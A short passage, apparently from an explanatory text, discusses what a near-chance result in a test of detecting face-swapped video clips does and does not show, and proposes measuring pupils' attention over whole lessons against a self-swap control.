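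A near-chance result doesn't rule out effects on responses that people can't report or wouldn't connect with editing, such as where they look or how confident a speaker seems. It also applies only to clips like those in the test. Ten-second clips can't show whether a slightly stiff face becomes tiresome over an hour-long lecture. To find out whether pupils pay as much attention to a face-swapped teacher as to an unaltered one, a psychologist would have to measure their attention during whole lessons and compare the swap with a self-swap of the same lesson.
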